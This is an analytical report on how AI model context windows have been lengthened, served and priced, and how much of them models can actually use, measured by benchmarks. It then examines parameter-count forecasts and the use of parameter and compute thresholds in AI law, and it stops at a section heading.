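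Developers now routinely pretrain on short texts and lengthen the window near the end of pretraining, because training on long texts throughout would waste compute on attention. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with a window of about 4,000 tokens, then extended the window to 32,000 and then 128,000 in two phases of 1,000 steps each. The extension took 119,000 GPU hours, about 4% of the total for V3. Meta extended the window of Llama 3.1 405B from 8,000 tokens to 128,000 in six stages, using about 800 billion of the model's roughly 15 trillion training tokens.

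Lengthening the context window takes such a small part of the training budget that window length is a poor guide to the rest of a model's training. Epoch AI's data contain several examples. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in its family, with a window of 1 million tokens. Two days later it released o3, one of the most capable models of the time, with a window of 200,000 tokens. Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has 4 billion parameters, has the same 128,000-token window as GPT-4.5, which was OpenAI's largest model up to then.

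Some advertised windows are much longer than the texts used in training. Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on texts of up to 256,000 tokens but advertised a window of 10 million, about 40 times as long, relying on the model's position encoding to generalize to longer texts.

### Smaller caches and more chips

Several changes to attention made long windows easier to serve. One is to let several heads share the same keys and values. Llama 3.1 70B has 64 query heads but 8 key-value heads, so eight query heads share each set. Without sharing, its key-value cache would need 2.6 megabytes per token, or 2.6 terabytes for a million tokens. Sharing doesn't reduce the number of comparisons, because each of the 64 query heads still makes its own.

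DeepSeek-V3 instead compresses the keys and values of all its heads into 576 numbers per layer. With 61 layers and 2 bytes per number, that comes to about 70 kilobytes per token, or 70 gigabytes for a million tokens. V3 has nearly ten times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 70B, but its cache is about a fifth the size. The memory needed for a long text therefore depends much more on the attention design than on the parameter count.

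Another problem was storing the results of the comparisons. A full table of scores for a million tokens would have a trillion entries and fill 2 terabytes for a single attention head. FlashAttention, a method from 2022, works through the text in small blocks and keeps only running totals, so the chip never stores the whole table. It does the same number of comparisons but spends much less time moving data.

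Developers can also split one long text across many chips. With 16 chips and a million tokens, each chip holds 62,500 tokens. In one method, ring attention, each chip compares its own queries with its own keys and then passes the keys and values to the next chip. After 16 rounds, the chips have compared every query with all the relevant keys. For Llama 3.1 70B, each chip would store about 20 gigabytes of cache instead of 328. The user gets an answer sooner, but the total arithmetic stays the same and the developer must pay for 16 chips.

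### Cheaper kinds of attention

A model has to make fewer comparisons between tokens to reduce the arithmetic itself. Epoch AI describes several designs that do this, all of which cut the work that grows with the square of the context length.

*Sliding-window attention* compares each token only with a fixed number of recent ones. With a limit of 1,000, a text of a million tokens takes about 1 billion comparisons per head instead of 500 billion. OpenAI used it in some layers of its open-weight gpt-oss models. A token in such a layer can't access distant tokens directly, but information from them can still reach it indirectly, because each layer passes information a little further along.

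*Linear attention* replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size summary, which the model updates after each token. The work per token therefore stays constant as the text gets longer. But like an LSTM's memory, the summary can't preserve every detail of a very long text.

*Sparse attention* keeps the whole text available but makes the full comparison only with selected tokens. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, first scores all earlier tokens, then applies ordinary attention to the 2,048 highest-scoring ones. The computation for scoring still grows with the square of the text's length, but each comparison takes much less work than in ordinary attention.

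Many recent models are hybrids of linear and full attention. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 have three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer. The full-attention layers can still look up exact details, and having fewer of them cuts the full-attention work by a factor of four. Because that work grows with the square of the text's length, the same amount of it only allows a text twice as long. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GLM-5.3-Flash go further by replacing the remaining full-attention layers with sparse ones.

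### How response times grow with length

Closed laboratories don't publish how their models handle attention, but outsiders can time the models' responses. In 2026, Epoch AI measured how long OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took to produce the first token of an answer. The prompts were passages from Project Gutenberg's free books and ranged from about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. Each ended with an instruction to reply "OK" without thinking, so most of the delay on long prompts came from processing the input.

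Epoch AI fitted the same curve to each model, with x as the length in millions of tokens:

seconds to first token = α + βx + γx²

If γ is close to zero, the time grows in proportion to the length. A larger γ means each additional token takes longer than the one before.

| Model | α | β | γ | 95% interval for γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.65 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 6.8 to 9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 11.6 | 10.4 | 9.0 to 13.0 |
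| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.47 | 13.1 | −0.2 | −1.2 to 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.80 | 20.4 | 1.6 | −6.3 to 9.7 |

Both GPT models clearly slow down quadratically as prompts get longer, while Claude Sonnet 5 is very close to linear. For GPT-5.6 Terra, an extra 10,000 tokens adds 0.07 seconds at a prompt length of 100,000 tokens but 0.22 seconds at 1 million. For Sonnet 5, it adds 0.13 seconds at both lengths. The results for Opus 5 also look linear but are too noisy to be sure, and the Opus 5 interval includes the value for Terra.

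A model whose response time grows quadratically with prompt length can still be fast at the lengths people can use today. By the fitted curves, Terra, whose curve is quadratic, takes about 1.3 seconds to start answering a prompt of 100,000 tokens, while Sonnet 5, whose fit is a straight line, takes 1.8. Sonnet 5 catches up only at about 900,000 tokens, where both take around 12 seconds. The difference would become serious with much longer windows, reaching 14 minutes for Terra and a little over 2 for Sonnet 5 at 10 million tokens. Epoch AI presents such figures as a stress test, not a forecast, because they lie far outside the range it measured.

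Epoch AI concludes that the two companies have made very different architectural choices, and that Claude relies less on full attention. That is the most natural explanation, but response times can't prove it. Anthropic might, for example, assign more chips to longer prompts, which would hide some quadratic growth from users. Queues and network traffic also affect the measurements, although Epoch AI found the same pattern with two other statistical methods that allow for these delays.

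OpenAI seems to be reducing the quadratic part too. The quadratic coefficient was 11.7 for GPT-6 Sol but 4.8 for GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6.1 Sol takes about a second longer than GPT-6 Sol at 50,000 tokens and about two seconds less at 850,000. The larger GPT-6 Astra still had a coefficient of 11.6.

### What long prompts cost in 2026

OpenAI charges more for long prompts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, any request with more than 272,000 input tokens costs twice the normal rate for input and 1.5 times the normal rate for output. The higher rates apply to the whole request, not just the tokens above the threshold. Anthropic charges the same rate per token at every length.

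GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are easy to compare because both have a standard price of $8 per million input tokens, according to TrustList and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The table shows only input costs.

| Length of prompt (tokens) | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| 272,000 | $2.18 | $2.18 |
| 300,000 | $4.80 | $2.40 |
| 900,000 | $14.40 | $7.20 |

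These prices fit the response times. On Terra's curve, excluding the fixed delay, processing takes 6.3 seconds per million tokens for a 100,000-token prompt and 12.4 for an 850,000-token prompt, so doubling the price is about right. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the increase is about 60%. But price is weak evidence of cost. OpenAI applies the same surcharge to GPT-6 Luna, which costs a hundredth as much as GPT-6 Astra, so the surcharge looks more like a general rule than a calculation for each model. Anthropic may also be accepting a lower profit on long prompts.

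Even at a flat rate, long contexts are expensive for agents because the agent resends the whole history at every step. Developers heavily discount cached text. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $0.20 per million cached tokens, so 100 steps with a history of 100,000 tokens cost $2 in cached input, and 100 steps with 900,000 tokens cost $18. On GPT-6.2 Astra, where cached input costs $0.40 per million tokens and the price doubles above the threshold, the same two jobs cost $4 and $72.

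Software can avoid these costs through compaction, which replaces the older parts of the history with a summary. The two companies' programming tools differ in the same way as their prices. Claude Code lets the Claude 5 models use the full million tokens by default. OpenAI's Codex compacts the history before it reaches 272,000 tokens, and senior OpenAI staff have advised users against raising that limit. With the default settings, Codex users therefore get about a quarter of GPT-5.6's advertised window.

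## How much of a context window a model can use

Meta's Llama 4 Scout accepts 10 million tokens, but in 2025 Epoch AI estimated that it could handle long-text tasks with 80% accuracy only up to 464 tokens, or about 350 words. OpenAI's o3 accepts 200,000 tokens and maintained the same accuracy up to about 126,000. Researchers call the longest input at which a model still reaches a stated accuracy on a stated task its *effective context length*.

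| Model | Date | Context window (tokens) | 80% accuracy length (tokens) | Share of window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | April 2025 | 10 million | 464 | 0.005% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 1 million | 2,434 | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 128,000 | 6,746 | 5% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 200,000 | 125,941 | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | June 2025 | 1 million | 876,930 | 88% |

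Epoch AI based the estimates on two benchmarks. Fiction.liveBench tests how well a model understands a story. In MRCR, a long conversation contains several similar passages, and the model has to return one of them. Epoch AI used the easiest version, which has two such passages. For each model and benchmark, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of the input length, then found the length at which the line crosses 80%. If a model scores 90% at 1,000 tokens and 70% at 100,000, that length is 10,000 tokens. Epoch AI published the average of the lengths from the two benchmarks.

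This method measures the difficulty of the task as well as the effect of length. A model that struggles with such questions even in short texts gets a very low figure, which probably explains part of Llama 4 Scout's result. The highest figures are uncertain because Fiction.liveBench stops at 192,000 tokens, so any longer crossing point on it is an extrapolation. Epoch AI also takes a plain average, so one very large crossing point can dominate the result. For 26 of the 56 models, Epoch AI had results from only one of the two benchmarks and used them to estimate the other, although the two are only loosely related (R² = 0.37).

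The estimates for Gemini 2.5 Pro varied widely between releases. The estimate was 122,505 tokens for the experimental release in March 2025 and 13,643 for the April preview, though both have the same version date in their names. It was 25,747 for the May release and 876,930 for the June release. The choice of test matters just as much. On the hardest version of MRCR, which has eight similar passages, the June release scored above 80% only at 8,000 tokens, about a hundredth of its figure in the table.

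### Finding one planted sentence

In the simplest long-context test, needle in a haystack, a model must retrieve a fact from one sentence inserted into a long text about something else. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) used a version with 125 combinations of sentence position and text length, which ranged from 16,000 to about 500,000 tokens.

Leading models now get nearly perfect scores on the test of finding a sentence planted in a long text. *SCOUT* (2026) lists GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open-weight Qwen3 model among them, and warns that such results create an illusion that the long-context problem is solved. The test is easy because the planted sentence is unrelated to the text around it, and the question often repeats some of the sentence's words. A high score shows that a model can find a sentence anywhere in its window, but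 not that it can follow an argument through the text.

Two older studies had already shown that models don't always make good use of text that fits in their context window. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) found that models used information best when it was near the beginning or end of the input and worst when it was in the middle. RULER (2024), a set of 13 synthetic tasks, also tested whether models could find several pieces of planted information, trace chains of variables and count words. Only about half of the models that advertised at least 32,000 tokens did well with inputs of 32,000 tokens.

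Both studies tested models that are long out of date, but newer models still show some of the same weakness in the middle of a text. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses among given options instead of writing free text. In texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, all three were least accurate when the supporting sentence was near the middle.

### Matching by meaning and telling similar passages apart

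NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark, removes the words shared by the question and the relevant passage. Suppose a novel mentions that a character lives beside the Eiffel Tower. The question might ask who has been to Paris, which takes one step of background knowledge, or who has been to France, which takes two. A search for "Paris" in the text would find nothing. In the original experiments, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens.

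The models in *General Decision Models* also lost accuracy on a multiple-choice version of NoLiMa, at lengths of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) extends the design to a million characters and requires the model to cite the sentence it relied on. Some of its texts include an extra sentence that states the linking fact. In others, the extra sentence contradicts common knowledge, for instance by putting the Eiffel Tower in Rome, so a model that answers from memory would get the question wrong.

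MRCR has the opposite difficulty, because far too much of the text matches the question. A conversation might contain eight poems about rain, and the model has to reproduce the third. It must find all the candidates and keep track of their order. Scores on this test have risen sharply. OpenAI gives these results for the version with eight similar passages:

| Model | 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 512,000 to 1 million tokens |
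|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |

GPT-6 Astra therefore makes few errors even close to the limit of its window. OpenAI ran the test itself and used a revised version of the benchmark, so the scores are not strictly comparable with those from 2025. The gap is still too large to dismiss, since the best model in Epoch AI's comparison did not stay above 80% beyond 8,000 tokens.

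### Combining evidence from the whole text

The hardest tests have answers that depend on many parts of the input. GraphWalks fills the window with a network of points, each named by a random code, and lists the links between them. In the "parents" task, the model must find every point that links to a given one. In the breadth-first search task, it must find every point exactly some number of steps away, so an error at one step carries over to the next. The score, F1, penalises both missing and wrong answers. Anthropic published these results in 2026:

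| Model | Parents, 256,000 tokens | Parents, 1 million | Search, 256,000 tokens | Search, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.96 | 97.5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.3 | 83.3 | 85.9 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.1 | 58.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 |

Mythos 5 loses only 2.5 points on the one-step task as the text grows to a million tokens, but almost 12 on the multi-step task. Comparisons between companies are rougher than comparisons between tasks, because Anthropic corrected an ambiguity in the scoring and clarified the instructions for its own models, but took GPT-5.5's scores from OpenAI.

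Results on realistic documents are similar, although most of those available cover older models. *CorpusQA* (2026) tests models on questions that require analysing a whole collection of documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 80.19 at 128,000 tokens to 50.73 at 1 million. It still did much better than the other two models tested at 1 million tokens, one of which, MiniMax-M1-80k, scored 11.63.

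Longer inputs can also lead a model to invent more. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median loss of accuracy was 10.4 percentage points, though one model showed no loss. Much of the loss came from answers about people or things that did not appear in the documents. GLM 4.5 Air made up such answers 3.4% of the time at the shorter length and 12.4% at the longer one. A model with 405 billion parameters fell from 12th place to 17th, behind several models a fraction of its size, so a high parameter count did not prevent it from losing accuracy on longer inputs.

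Anthropic has since changed how it tests long contexts. The long-context section of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 contains only one test, ProgramBench, in which an agent gets a compiled program and its documentation and must rebuild the source code. Some attempts use the full window of a million tokens. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden tests, Fable 5 86.3% and Opus 5 85.4%. ProgramBench is closer to real work than a test on a network of random codes, but it measures long-context ability less specifically, because a model can also fail because it programs poorly.

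### Why accuracy falls

Irrelevant text competes for attention. When a model reads a token, it turns its comparisons with the other tokens into weights that add up to 1. Suppose one relevant token scores 10 points higher than each of the others in a text of n tokens. Its weight is then:

weight = e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + n − 1)

The relevant token gets 96% of the attention weight in a text of 1,000 tokens, 18% in one of 100,000, and 2% in one of a million. Real models do much better than this example suggests because they have many attention heads and can learn to separate the scores more widely. But they still need a larger difference in score to find the same token in a longer text, and near-copies of the right passage, as in MRCR, make that difference harder to achieve.

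A shortage of long training examples makes the problem worse. Developers usually extend the window near the end of pretraining, and few natural texts contain a question whose answer depends on something 500,000 tokens earlier. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) describes the result as shallow adaptation, in which a model does well up to some length and then fails abruptly. Its evidence comes from one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, whose F1 score fell from 0.556 to 0.302 at around 43% of its maximum context length. The researchers left every text at its natural length, so the longer texts came with different questions, and harder questions may explain some of the drop.

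Further training can help. Epoch AI's data list several models twice, apparently once without reasoning and once with up to 8,000 tokens of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the effective length is four to eight times greater with reasoning. Reasoning lets a model copy out the relevant passages and then work from its own short notes.

Longer input also seems to reduce performance by itself. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) gave five models problems in mathematics, question answering and programming, padded with irrelevant material. Even when the models could repeat all the relevant information perfectly, their performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, at lengths well within their windows. Performance still fell when the researchers replaced the padding with blank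 space, or masked it so that the models could attend only to the relevant tokens.

Competition for attention can't explain the masked result, because masked tokens get no weight. But the relevant tokens were still at positions they would not have in a short text, so unfamiliar positions are one possible cause. Asking the model to recite the evidence before solving the problem recovered some of the loss. These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and the near-perfect MRCR scores of 2026 make it doubtful that losses are still as large.

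### A counting test of 205 models

Models are weak at counting repeated items, and newer ones have hardly improved. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked models to count a row of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated between commas. They lengthened the row step by step and defined *counting capacity* as the length up to which a model gives the exact number more often than not.

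The median counting capacity across 205 models was 50 items, and the highest was 627. The median model stopped counting correctly after using 0.045% of its advertised window. Between the oldest and newest groups of models, the median context window grew about 80-fold and the median counting capacity 1.6-fold. Accuracy fell abruptly as the number of items increased. Claude Fable 5, for example, gave the right number almost every time up to 317 items and then failed within a narrow range. In certain models, some wrong answers were off by exactly 100.

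Dai and Fan chose identical items because no single token in the row records the total. A model that writes "25 so far" can't mark where it stopped, because every item looks the same. This may be why reasoning did not help. Across 77 models that can run with or without reasoning, the median change in capacity was zero, although the reasoning versions typically wrote 224 times as many tokens. Reasoning did help models follow objects through a series of swaps, where they can write down each object's position. Of 13 models that can run either way, 12 improved, and the median improvement across all 13 was a factor of 4.6.

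The study is a poor guide to how much of a window is usable for ordinary reading. Fifty letters and their commas are only about a hundred tokens, so models start failing long before length would normally matter. The results also depend on the format. One frontier model counted to 89 when the items were separated by commas, but only to 19 when they were separated by section signs. Dai and Fan also disabled tools, whereas an agent could count the letters with one line of code. The test does show that a developer can lengthen a window without improving a model's ability to keep a running total of what is in it.

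Counting capacity is, however, related to model size. Across the 103 models with public parameter counts, its correlation with total parameters was 0.69, and the active parameter count added nothing further. Its correlation with coding scores was weaker, at 0.31. But larger models also tend to be newer and better trained, which may explain part of the correlation with size.

### How fast usable length has grown

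Other abilities have improved much faster. Epoch AI estimated that the longest input top models can handle with 80% accuracy grew more than 250-fold in the nine months to June 2025. That figure comes from a fitted line that, like Epoch AI's trend for window length, is probably too steep. The earliest models all count as leading ones, including one with an effective length of 57 tokens. The record rose 128-fold, from 6,855 tokens for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 876,930 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Gemini 2.5 Pro result is doubtful, and without it the rise is 21-fold.

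Even a 21-fold gain in nine months was far faster than context windows were growing at the time. It could not continue for long, because a model's effective length can't exceed its window. The trend corresponds to growth of about 3,000-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 200-fold to 20,000-fold, and at that rate the best model would have needed a window of 2.6 billion tokens by June 2026. Later progress appears instead as higher scores on harder tests within a million tokens.

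Longer windows would still allow work that does not fit today. *CorpusQA* includes collections of 4 million and 10 million tokens, which no model in the study could take in at once. Epoch AI calculates that 10 million tokens would cover about six hours of computer use recorded as screenshots, and 10 billion would cover about eight months. If text and audio were enough to record the work, around 40 million tokens might hold several months of it. A model could then learn a job from its own experience without changing its weights. A written summary would lose some of that experience, especially know-how that people find hard to put into words.

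Belcak and colleagues argue that long windows are unnecessary because an agent can keep a long text as a file and read only the parts it needs. They tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 13 benchmarks, including programming jobs, customer service, questions about long documents and RULER. With frequent compaction, the models lost little or no accuracy while using contexts of roughly 16,000 to 50,000 tokens. On programming tasks, their performance did not collapse even when they were limited to one action per context.

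This is good evidence that many supposedly long-context tasks do not need a long context. It is weaker evidence about tasks that draw on the months of experience Epoch AI has in mind, because the benchmarks have clear questions and the agents could search files from a command line. An agent can look up a fact when the question makes clear what is needed, but it may be unclear in advance which details of last month's work will matter.

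### How agents work past the window

Agents use up a window quickly because every command, error message and search result adds to the history. *LOCA-bench* (2026) tests agents while increasing the amount of material in their environment. Most models completed over 70% of tasks at 8,000 tokens, but accuracy fell quickly as the material grew, and at longer lengths frontier models succeeded two to three times as often as open-weight ones. An agent can also go wrong well before its window is full. Epoch AI cites Vending-Bench, where models running a simulated vending-machine business sometimes lose track of what they are doing and lose large sums of money.

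Compaction lets an agent handle far more text than its window holds. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, Anthropic let Claude Mythos 5 process up to 10 million tokens and compacted the history whenever it reached 200,000. The model answered 88.0% of the questions correctly, using at most about a fifth of its window at a time.

Each summary can leave out a detail that matters later, such as why an earlier repair failed. OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, therefore lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes across context windows instead of repeatedly compressing everything into one summary. The model can also search earlier windows for details missing from the notes.

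The choice of memory system can make a large difference to how well the same model performs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on unfamiliar games whose rules a player must work out by trial and error. In the standard set-up, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The alternative set-up preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and used compaction for longer conversations.

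| Reasoning effort | Own notes only | Preserved reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The alternative also cost less at every level of effort. At maximum effort, the bill fell from about $26,000 to $17,000, presumably because the model did not have to work out the same things again. ARC Prize changed two things at once, so the results don't show how much each change contributed. The model's weights and maximum window were the same in both set-ups.

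Delegation lets an agent use more than one context window. A lead agent assigns parts of a job to other copies of the model, called subagents, which each work in their own window and report back. On BrowseComp, delegation raised Mythos 5's score from 88.0% to 93.3%. A fixed team of ten agents was 2.7 times as fast as a single agent but no faster than a team of five, and larger teams used more tokens. Anthropic says that the newer Claude Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents. With a million tokens each, a thousand agents could hold a billion tokens, but each would have only its own share in context, and the lead agent would depend on their reports.

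### Longer tasks with similar windows

METR's time horizon grew much faster than context windows over the same period. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Because the tasks changed, the 27-fold increase is approximate. Meanwhile, the leading developers' windows levelled off at about 1 million tokens.

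At Epoch AI's rate of 500 tokens a second, a screen recording of 27 hours of work would be about 49 million tokens. Agents can do such jobs in much smaller windows because they work mostly with text, discard what they no longer need and may finish sooner than a person would. The longer horizons must therefore have come mainly from better models and better memory management.

Counting capacity may predict the time horizon better than window length does. Dai and Fan found that models with a higher capacity tend to have longer METR horizons, even after allowing for their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (partial correlation 0.74). Of the three benchmarks most closely related to counting, this was clearly true only of METR's horizon. This may be because an agent must still combine its notes into a picture of the whole job at every step, so a limited ability to combine them would restrict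 how many it can use. But the result covers only 24 models, and adding counting capacity to the index did not reliably improve predictions of the horizon for models from developers left out of the fit.

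## Size measures in forecasts and laws, and what could replace them

In August 2021, Andrew Feldman, the head of the chip company Cerebras, told *Wired* that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters, a figure he said came from talking to OpenAI. By early 2023, an image showing GPT-3 as a small dot beside an enormous GPT-4 was circulating on social media. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dismissed it that January. The usual outside estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion parameters, less than 2% of the rumoured size.

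Anyone could have checked the rumour that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters in 2021. Kaplan and colleagues advised making a model about five times larger for every tenfold increase in compute, which favoured large models more than any later scaling law did. Even by that rule, a model with 100 trillion parameters would have needed several thousand times GPT-3's training compute. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 70 times GPT-3's.

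### Synapses and gigahertz

The rumour that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters spread partly because 100 trillion is also a common estimate of the number of synapses (connections between nerve cells) in a human brain. Some writers inferred that the model would match the brain in size and might match it in ability.

A synapse and a parameter can hold different amounts of information. *Nanoconnectomic Upper Bound on the Variability of Synaptic Plasticity* (Bartol et al., 2015) measured synapses in a rat's hippocampus and estimated that each could store about 4.7 bits. At that rate, a human brain with 100 trillion synapses would hold about 59 terabytes. Kimi K3 has one thirty-sixth as many parameters as the brain has synapses, but at 16 bits per parameter it takes up about a tenth as much storage. Rounding K3's weights to 4 bits would reduce its storage to about a fortieth of the brain's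 and might barely change what the model can do.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, drew the opposite conclusion from the same comparison in 2023. He pointed out that GPT-4, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain, knew far more than any one person, and suggested that its learning algorithm might be better than the brain's. The hundredfold difference in size is not much use for predicting when AI will reach human ability if it can support either conclusion.

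Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) was a more careful attempt. She used estimates of the brain's computation to guess how large a model would have to be to transform the economy, worked out the compute needed to train it, and estimated when someone could afford that much. Her compute estimates spanned many orders of magnitude, and her median date was around 2050. Two years later she revised it to about 2040.

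In April 2023, a month after GPT-4's release, Altman said people paid far too much attention to parameter counts. He compared the size race to the gigahertz race of the 1990s and 2000s, when chip makers advertised ever higher clock speeds. Clock speeds levelled off in the mid-2000s because faster chips ran too hot, and later performance gains came from doing more work per cycle and adding processor cores.

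Altman had an obvious interest in playing down a figure that OpenAI had just stopped publishing, but he was largely right for the next two years, as leading models became smaller and more capable. His analogy with clock speeds has held up less well since 2025, because parameter counts started growing again and clock speeds never did to the same extent. Altman had allowed for this, saying that parameter counts would probably trend upwards.

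### Erdil's 2024 predictions

In December 2024, Erdil gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models, which he expected in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. OpenAI called GPT-4.5 its largest model yet, so it almost certainly has more than GPT-4. Musk's remarks imply about 3 trillion parameters for Grok 3. But no open-weight model released in those six months reached 1.8 trillion. Llama 4 Behemoth would have, but Meta previewed it and never released it. Erdil had named GPT-5 and Claude 4 as examples of the next generation, but their sizes are not public.

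The prediction therefore can't be settled. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Erdil would get 0.04 if he was right and 0.64 if he was wrong, compared with 0.25 for someone who had said 50%.

His second prediction gave a 60% chance that the largest frontier models would grow less than tenfold in the three years after that generation appeared, or until about mid-2028. He expected the new generation to be about GPT-4's size or slightly larger, so tenfold growth would mean at least 18 trillion parameters. Kimi K3, the largest released model of known size, has 2.8 trillion. The record would reach about 7 trillion by mid-2028 at the 57% yearly growth measured from GPT-3, or about 18 trillion at the 160% measured from the low point of 2024. Erdil seems likely to be right, though closed models could grow tenfold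 without the public knowing.

Erdil also estimated that a model with 100 trillion parameters would be priced at $3,000 per million output tokens and would generate 10 to 20 tokens a second. An answer of 10,000 tokens would therefore cost $30 and take at least eight minutes. He guessed that most customers would do better with a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that reasoned for longer, and developers have so far acted as though he was right.

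Forecasts of loss have been much more accurate than forecasts of size. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with the same methods and at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The rumour that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters was based only on an analogy. OpenAI could not predict every skill as accurately as the loss.

### Parameter counts in law

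The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses parameter counts in two places. Recital 98, in the explanatory preamble, treats a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general enough to count as a general-purpose model. Annex XIII lists criteria the European Commission can use to decide that such a model poses systemic risk, starting with the number of parameters. The other criteria are the size and quality of the training data, training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, and the numbers of business and individual users.

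President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by its having "at least tens of billions of parameters". Of two models released the month before, Falcon-180B met the size criterion and Mistral 7B did not, although Epoch AI gives them almost identical capability scores. The order did not say whether to count total or active parameters. OpenAI's later gpt-oss-20b has about 21 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion per token, so it would meet the criterion only if total parameters were counted. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

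Both texts also contained a compute threshold, which in practice mostly determined which models they covered. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and its developer must notify the Commission. The American order required reports on models above 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

Compute appealed to lawmakers because it depends on both parameter count and training length. Llama 3 8B has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters but took more than twice the compute to train, and it is the better model. A developer can't avoid a compute threshold just by training a smaller model for longer. Large training runs are also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Developers also know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts.

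In its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission replaced the billion-parameter mark with an indicative threshold of 10²³ FLOP, combined with the ability to generate text, speech, images or video. By the 6ND rule, a model with a billion parameters would need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach the compute threshold.

### Do compute thresholds work?

Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast to support a fixed threshold. For example, she noted that Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon-180B. Llama 3 8B also took about a fifth of the compute by the 6ND rule (7.2 × 10²³ FLOP against 3.8 × 10²⁴), so a compute threshold could have ranked the two models in the wrong order, just as a parameter threshold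 would.

Hooker also pointed out that training compute leaves out much of what makes a model useful, such as tools and longer reasoning, and that developers can reasonably disagree about what to count, such as the compute used to generate synthetic training text. She recommended adjusting thresholds to each year's models, defining more clearly what counts, and combining compute with other measures of risk.

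In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) accepted that compute is an imperfect proxy but defended it as a first filter. Compute correlates with capability, developers can calculate it early, and outsiders can partly verify it from the chips used. In their scheme, exceeding the threshold leads to notification and testing, and the test results determine which safeguards the developer needs. The developer of a harmless model that exceeds the threshold would therefore face some paperwork and testing, but not a ban.

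Their defence answers much of Hooker's case, but a filter must still catch the models that matter. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that frontier AI laws assumed capability would come from scaling up pretraining, just as companies were turning to reasoning. That concern has held up better than his view that pretraining might be reaching its limits, which looks less likely after OpenAI's training loss fell quickly in 2026.

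California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ FLOP to define a frontier model, 机器之心 notes. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than that, which is the clearest evidence that the threshold now misses models at the frontier. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, so a developer that is subject to the law because of one very large model may still owe no report for a capable model below the threshold.

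Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a tenfold cut in the threshold, to 10²⁵. If algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, that cut would offset about 15 months of progress. At the earlier estimate of 2.8-fold a year, it would offset about 27 months. At either rate, lawmakers would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each cut would cover more developers whose models are far from the frontier.

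### Pachocki's case for limits on loss

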